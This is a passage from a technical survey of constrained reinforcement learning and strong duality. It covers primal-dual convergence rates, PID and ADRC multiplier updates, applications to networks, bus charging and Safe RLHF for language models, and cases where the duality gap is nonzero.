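Other researchers change the optimization so that the last policy (the last iterate) is itself nearly optimal. They usually use entropy regularization, which adds a small bonus, with weight τ, for choosing actions unpredictably. For any given multipliers, the weighted problem then has a single best policy, which is random.

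In the monitoring problem, all policies earn the same weighted reward at λ_1 = λ_2 = 1, so they differ only in their bonus. The bonus is largest when the agent chooses between its two actions with equal probability, which is the optimal policy. This match comes from the symmetry of the example. In general, the bonus moves the policy away from the constrained optimum, so τ has to be small, and a small τ slows convergence.

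Ding and colleagues combined the entropy bonus with a quadratic term in the multiplier, and updated the policy and the multiplier at the same time, using the same step size. They proved that after about 1/ε⁶ iterations, the last policy comes within ε of the optimal reward and violates the constraint by at most ε. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes about a million times as many iterations.

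They also proposed an "optimistic" method, which predicts the next policy and multiplier, then makes the actual update using gradients at the predicted point. Its error shrinks geometrically, but the proof assumes that all optimal policies visit the states in the same proportions and that any state can be the starting state. With either method, tightening the constraint slightly in training can remove the remaining violation. In a small experiment, a standard primal-dual method oscillated and ended on a policy that violated the constraint, while both new methods ended on policies that satisfied it.

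Lu and colleagues return to dual descent and add the entropy bonus to each weighted problem. After the last multiplier update, their algorithm solves one more regularized problem at the final multipliers and outputs that policy. Many earlier proofs assumed that the agent could start in any state. For finite state and action spaces, theirs needs only Slater's condition, though the main theorems also take the policy updates to be exact, without estimation error. The cost of bringing the reward loss and the constraint violations down to order ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, depends on the version of the algorithm:

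| Version | Policy-gradient evaluations |
|---|---|
| Solve each weighted problem accurately | 1/ε⁴ |
| The same, with a quadratic penalty on the multipliers | 1/ε² |
| One policy update per multiplier update, with the penalty | 1/ε⁵ |
| The same, starting from an accurate solution of the first weighted problem | 1/ε^3.5 |

The last two versions are the kind of primal-dual methods that practitioners use. Making ε ten times smaller takes about 3,200 times as many evaluations with the 1/ε^3.5 version, and a million times as many iterations under the 2023 rate.

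Lu and colleagues extend the 1/ε^3.5 rate to policies that are log-linear in a fixed set of features, provided that the features approximate the action values to within order ε⁴. They leave large-scale control tasks and general function approximation, which would include neural networks, to future work. Their results show that a zero gap can lead to a single nearly safe policy, but they do not yet cover the networks that Paternain et al. had in mind in 2019.

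### Violations during learning

Even if the final policy is guaranteed to be safe, the agent might cause damage while learning. Dual descent starts with all multipliers at zero, so its first policy ignores the constraints. Each multiplier rises only after a policy has violated the corresponding constraint.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) analyzes this delay using control theory. The standard update adds up past shortfalls, which engineers call integral control. The agent violates the constraint many times before the sum is large enough to change the policy. The sum then takes just as long to fall, which makes the policy too cautious. The paper's PID update adds a proportional term, which responds to the current shortfall, and a derivative term, which responds to how quickly the shortfall is changing. This update reduced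 oscillation and set a new record on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

Later comparisons are less favorable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and standard multiplier updates, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, PID lowered the average safety cost from 16.65 to 13.72 but raised the 99th percentile of that cost from 64 to 83. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, PID almost eliminated oscillation but earned far less reward than the best policy. *CSPO* (2026) also notes that PID adds more settings to tune.

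Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use a more elaborate controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It estimates how noise and policy changes are shifting the safety cost, and compensates for the shift. It also starts with a limit close to the agent's current cost and tightens it gradually, which avoids a sudden jump in the multiplier. They tested it with several learning algorithms, including the widely used PPO and TRPO. The table gives the percentage of constraint violations during training on two simulated tasks, with the spread across runs:

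| Task and algorithm | Standard update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68 ± 19 | 62 ± 11 | 42 ± 15 |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55 ± 7 | 45 ± 3 | 29 ± 4 |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81 ± 19 | 72 ± 25 | 47 ± 22 |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64 ± 23 | 49 ± 15 | 34 ± 8 |

ADRC had the lowest average in every row, although the runs with PPO varied widely. ADRC made little difference on RacecarGoal with two other learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and violation rates there stayed near 70%. The lowest rate in the table, 29%, would still be unacceptable for a robot learning among people.

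The same paper evaluates final policies on a simulated swimmer. The violation rate was 14% with PPO and 12% with TRPO, compared with 28% and 38% under PID. These figures do not show directly whether the policies satisfy their constraints, because a CMDP limits the average cost and allows some runs to exceed the limit.

Oscillation gets worse when a limit must hold in every state instead of on average. Each state then needs its own multiplier, which a neural network has to supply. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that when the network overshoots in one state, the error spreads to similar states. They add a quadratic penalty, which responds immediately to a violation, and train the network to match a calculated target for each multiplier. On eight simulated tasks, their method gave much steadier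 training than standard updates and the best overall balance of reward and safety. PID also reduced the oscillation, but it often lowered reward.

They prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. But the proof assumes the reward is concave and the constraints are convex in the policy. CMDPs generally don't satisfy this assumption, so the zero-gap theorem had to use occupation measures. The authors say that occupation measures are difficult to extend to their setting, which has infinitely many constraints.

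## How has safe reinforcement learning used the result, and where does it not apply?

Lee and colleagues credit the 2019 paper with giving "theoretical support to primal-dual approaches," and engineers cite it for the same purpose. The theorem applies only when a single decision-maker can randomize its actions, the dynamics are fixed, every limit applies to an expected sum of rewards, and some policy meets all the limits by some margin. Engineers have also cited it for problems that violate one of these conditions.

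### From strong duality to sample sizes

A zero duality gap does not determine how long training takes. Ding and others made an early attempt at this question in 2020 with a primal-dual version of the natural policy gradient, which scales each step by how much it changes the policy. According to Chen and colleagues, the reward loss and constraint violation of such methods shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T iterations, so making both ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many iterations.

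Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, work out how many episodes an agent needs when it must learn the dynamics by acting. Their agent builds a model from its own data and runs a primal-dual method in that model. Where data are scarce, it overestimates rewards and underestimates costs, which encourages exploration. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, it needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a policy whose reward is within ε of optimal and whose cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. This is the same number of episodes as for problems without constraints.

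If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number of episodes rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the limit. Duality explains the extra factor. To allow for estimation errors, the agent has to aim for a slightly stricter limit. Slater's condition bounds the multiplier by about H/ζ, so tightening the limit by one unit lowers the reward by at most that much. To lose no more than ε, the agent can tighten the limit by only about εζ/H, so it must estimate costs to within that amount. Replacing ε with εζ/H in the first formula gives the second. With 50 steps per episode and ζ = 1, the strict guarantee takes 2,500 times as many episodes.

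### Networks and electric buses

In *A Constrained RL Approach for Cost-Efficient Delivery of Latency-Sensitive Applications*, Aygün, Vitale and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a communication network whose packets become useless if they arrive late. The controllers minimize transmission costs while delivering at least 70% of one stream and 60% of another on time. They cite the zero gap as "enabling the dual subgradient algorithm to find the optimal policy." The theorem does not establish this, because even the optimal multipliers may not determine the policy.

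The paper does not mention Slater's condition, but it probably holds, since the trained agents kept deliveries above both targets. The choice of policies is a more serious problem. Aygün and colleagues define a policy as one fixed action in each state, whereas the theorem needs randomized policies. They also divide the decisions among several agents: one chooses routes for the whole network, and an agent at each node decides what to send, hold or drop based only on the local queues. The theorem therefore does not rule out a duality gap.

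The method still worked well in simulation. It cost less than two standard routing methods, and at the highest traffic level it met both targets, while one of the standard methods missed a target. As a safeguard that does not depend on duality, the researchers saved a policy only if it met the targets, the multipliers had settled and the average reward was the highest so far.

*Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2025) restates both theorems for a fleet of electric buses. A central agent assigns chargers, and a separate agent for each bus sets that bus's charging power. The constraint limits the expected shortfall below a 20% battery reserve, summed over all buses and time steps in a day.

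They call Slater's condition "typically mild and easily met in practice" but do not check it. It probably holds, because the trained policy had no shortfall in two of three test runs with the smaller fleet. But their proof covers only the charger assignments, with the charging agents' behavior held fixed. They assert the same result for the charging agents, which act separately on local information. Even if neither level had a duality gap, improving the two levels in turn might not find the best combination.

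The bound for neural networks does not help much here either. It contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), but the bus problem adds up costs over one day without discounting. The limit on the expected shortfall is also very tight. By the paper's definitions, it is 0.025 kWh, while six empty buses would be 288 kWh short in a single step. The theorem applies only if some policy can meet the limit after it is tightened by at least 288ε, so the network would have to match any policy to within ε = 0.0001 in every state.

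In the experiments, adjusting the multipliers worked much better than a fixed penalty, even though Qi and colleagues had tuned the penalty by grid search:

| Fleet | Method | Days with a shortfall | Average operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses | Fixed penalty | 8.9% | 12.85 |
| 6 buses | Adjusted multipliers | 0.8% | 12.63 |
| 20 buses | Fixed penalty | 13.0% | 49.65 |
| 20 buses | Adjusted multipliers | 1.1% | 46.11 |

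This is good evidence for the training method, but it does not show that the duality gap is zero.

### Helpful and harmless language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns which answers people prefer, and training then makes the language model favor answers with high rewards. Safe RLHF, which Dai and others introduced in 2023, learns a reward model from judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model from judgments of harmfulness. It maximizes the expected reward subject to a limit on the expected cost, and adjusts a multiplier during training. The objective also penalizes moving away from a reference model, with weight β.

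Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that this problem is already a concave maximization problem if the policy can be any probability distribution over complete answers. The expected reward and cost are linear in these probabilities, and the penalty is convex. Ordinary convex duality then gives a zero gap under Slater's condition, so the 2019 theorem is not needed. The distribution over complete answers plays the same role as the occupation measure in a CMDP. If we described the policy by its next-token probabilities instead, the problem would no longer be convex, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

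Like an entropy bonus, the penalty removes ties, so exactly one distribution maximizes the Lagrangian for each multiplier λ. It gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β),

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward and c(y) is its cost.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives each half the time. One is helpful but harmful, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The other is a refusal, with a reward and cost of 0. If the limit on expected cost is 0.2, the model may give the harmful answer at most 20% of the time. The multiplier that produces a 20% share is 2.39 when the KL penalty has weight β = 1, and 1.14 when β = 0.1. The weaker penalty makes the harmful share much more sensitive to errors in the multiplier. If the multiplier is 0.1 too low, the share rises to 22% for β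 = 1, but to 40% for β = 0.1.

Chittepu and colleagues use this formula to avoid retraining the model. Their method, LARA, estimates λ from a small set of prompts. It can use binary search because the expected cost never rises as λ increases. LARA then scores several sampled answers by r − λc and can return the highest-scoring one, though this only approximates the ideal distribution. In the example, the refusal scores higher at either multiplier, so with four samples LARA returns a harmful answer only if all four are harmful, which happens about 6% of the time. This is safer than the limit requires but less helpful than it allows. In the paper's experiments, choosing the best of several samples gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that leave the model unchanged, and came close to the results of fine-tuning.

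Fine-tuning, as in Safe RLHF, is harder to analyze, because the Lagrangian is not concave in the network's weights.

### Independent agents

Chen and colleagues give an example with two agents in a single state, each of which chooses 0 or 1 at every step. The agents earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Both must choose 0 in at least 1/16 of the steps, and both must choose 1 in at least 1/16. The discount factor is 1/2, so the discount weights add up to 2.

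The agents randomize independently, so their best option is for both to choose 0 with probability 1/4 (or both with probability 3/4), which earns 2 × (1/16 + 9/16) = 5/4. If they could see the same coin toss at each step, they could always match and earn 2. Slater's condition holds because choosing 0 half the time strictly satisfies both constraints.

For any multipliers, the Lagrangian is largest when both agents always choose 0 or both always choose 1, which requires no coordination. The dual optimum is therefore 2, and the gap is 3/4. The zero-gap proof fails here because it uses the average of these two policies' occupation measures, which agents can produce only with a shared source of randomness.

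In a simulation, primal-dual training alternated between the two policies, each of which violates one constraint. Chen and colleagues propose a method without multipliers. Each agent adjusts its policy to improve the value of a violated constraint, or to improve the objective if no constraint is violated. From suitable starting points, this method came close to the optimal policy. But in a second example, where the agents had to match at least 90% of the time, they never satisfied the constraint if their initial probabilities of choosing 0 added up to 1, whereas the primal-dual method found the optimum in one iteration.

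### Uncertain dynamics

A designer who does not know the exact dynamics may want a policy to satisfy its constraints under the worst plausible dynamics. Ma and colleagues show that this requirement can create a duality gap even with one agent. The worst dynamics for the objective may differ from the worst dynamics for a constraint, so a single occupation measure no longer determines both values. Each worst-case value is also a minimum over several possible dynamics, so it is not linear in the policy's occupation measure under any one of them.

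Their example has a home state, which pays the objective reward, and an away state, which pays the constraint reward. From home, the agent can stay or try to leave. An attempt fails with a probability between p_low and p_high. From away, the agent always returns home at the next step. The worst case for the objective is that attempts rarely fail, and the worst case for the constraint is that they often do. If the constraint value must be at least c, and R = (1 − p_low)/(1 − p_high), then

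P* = 1/(1 − γ) − cR / (1 + c(1 − γ)(R − 1)),

D* = 1/(1 − γ) − cR · (1 + γ(1 − p_high)) / (1 + γ(1 − p_low)).

Without uncertainty, R = 1, and both values equal 1/(1 − γ) − c. The paper's numerical illustration uses γ = 0.5, p_low = 0.25, p_high = 0.75 and c = 1, but no policy can meet the threshold c = 1 because the worst-case constraint value is at most 2/9. With c = 1/9, Slater's condition holds, and the formulas give P* = 1.700 and D* = 1.727, a small gap of 3/110.

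Ma and colleagues also avoid multipliers. Their algorithm, RRPO, updates the policy to reduce any constraint violation larger than a set tolerance. If there is none, it tries to improve on the best objective value found so far. The bound on its reward loss shrinks with training but keeps a term proportional to the amount of uncertainty. In a grid test, RRPO learned a longer, safer path, while a similar method that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest one. Ma and colleagues note that a positive duality gap does not prove that primal-dual training will fail.

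### Rare but severe violations

Even when the gap is zero, a limit on expected cumulative cost restricts only the average. The bus fleet could use up its allowance of 0.025 kWh with a trivial shortfall of that size every day, or with one bus falling 25 kWh below its reserve for a single step on one day in a thousand. The second policy violates the reserve far less often but is much more likely to strand passengers. Similarly, if a language model is trained with a cost model that can give negative scores, very harmless answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others.

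In *Safe Policies*, Paternain and colleagues start from the stricter requirement that the agent stay in a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Standard algorithms cannot optimize this probability directly, so the paper instead limits the average probability of being unsafe at each step. This limit has to be much tighter than δ. If a run has 100 steps and δ is 5%, an agent that is unsafe for five steps in every run would meet an average limit of 5% but never complete a safe run.

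The paper therefore lowers the limit on the average from δ to δ/100. The agent can then be unsafe for at most 0.05 steps per run on average. Since every unsafe run contains at least one unsafe step, at most 5% of runs can be unsafe. The zero-gap theorem applies again, because the new limit is on an expected sum. But the new limit can rule out acceptable policies. An agent that leaves the safe set for 50 steps in 1% of runs is unsafe for 0.5 steps per run on average, so it meets the original requirement but not the new one.

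For tasks without a fixed end, the guarantee covers only steps up to a chosen time T and requires the expected discounted unsafe time to be at most δγ^T. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 5%, this limit is 0.018 for T = 100 but only 0.000002 for T = 1,000. A limit this small leaves very little slack for Slater's condition.

Lee and colleagues replace the average with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction β of outcomes. If a step's reward is −10 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, its mean is −0.5, but its CVaR for the worst 10% is −5. They calculate CVaR by maximizing the expected value of t − max(0, t − r)/β over a number t, where r is the reward. For any fixed t, this is an ordinary expected reward, so the zero-gap theorem applies. The algorithm must also search for the best t, and the proof requires Slater's condition to hold for a range of values around that t.

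This method measures the risk of individual steps, weighted by the occupation measure, rather than the risk of whole runs. If two agents have the same occupation measure, it therefore assigns them the same risk, even if one is briefly in danger in every run and the other is in danger throughout a few runs.

Limiting the peak cost, the highest cost reached during a run, can create a duality gap. In the earlier example, the agent stays in state A with probability q or moves permanently to state B, with γ = 0.9. This time, B gives a reward of 1 per step but has a cost of 1, and the expected peak cost must be at most 0.5. If q is below 1, the agent eventually reaches B, so the peak cost is 1. Only q = 1 meets the limit, which gives P* = 0. The peak cost of that policy is 0, so Slater's condition holds.

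The Lagrangian is 0.5λ for always staying and 9 − 0.5λ for leaving at once, the best alternative. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 9, so D* and the gap are both 4.5. The proof fails because the occupation measure does not determine the expected peak. If the agent tosses a coin before the start and then either always stays or leaves at once, it earns 4.5 on average with an expected peak of 0.5. A policy with q = 0.909 has the same occupation measure and also earns 4.5, but its peak is 1. Letting the agent remember the coin toss would close the gap.
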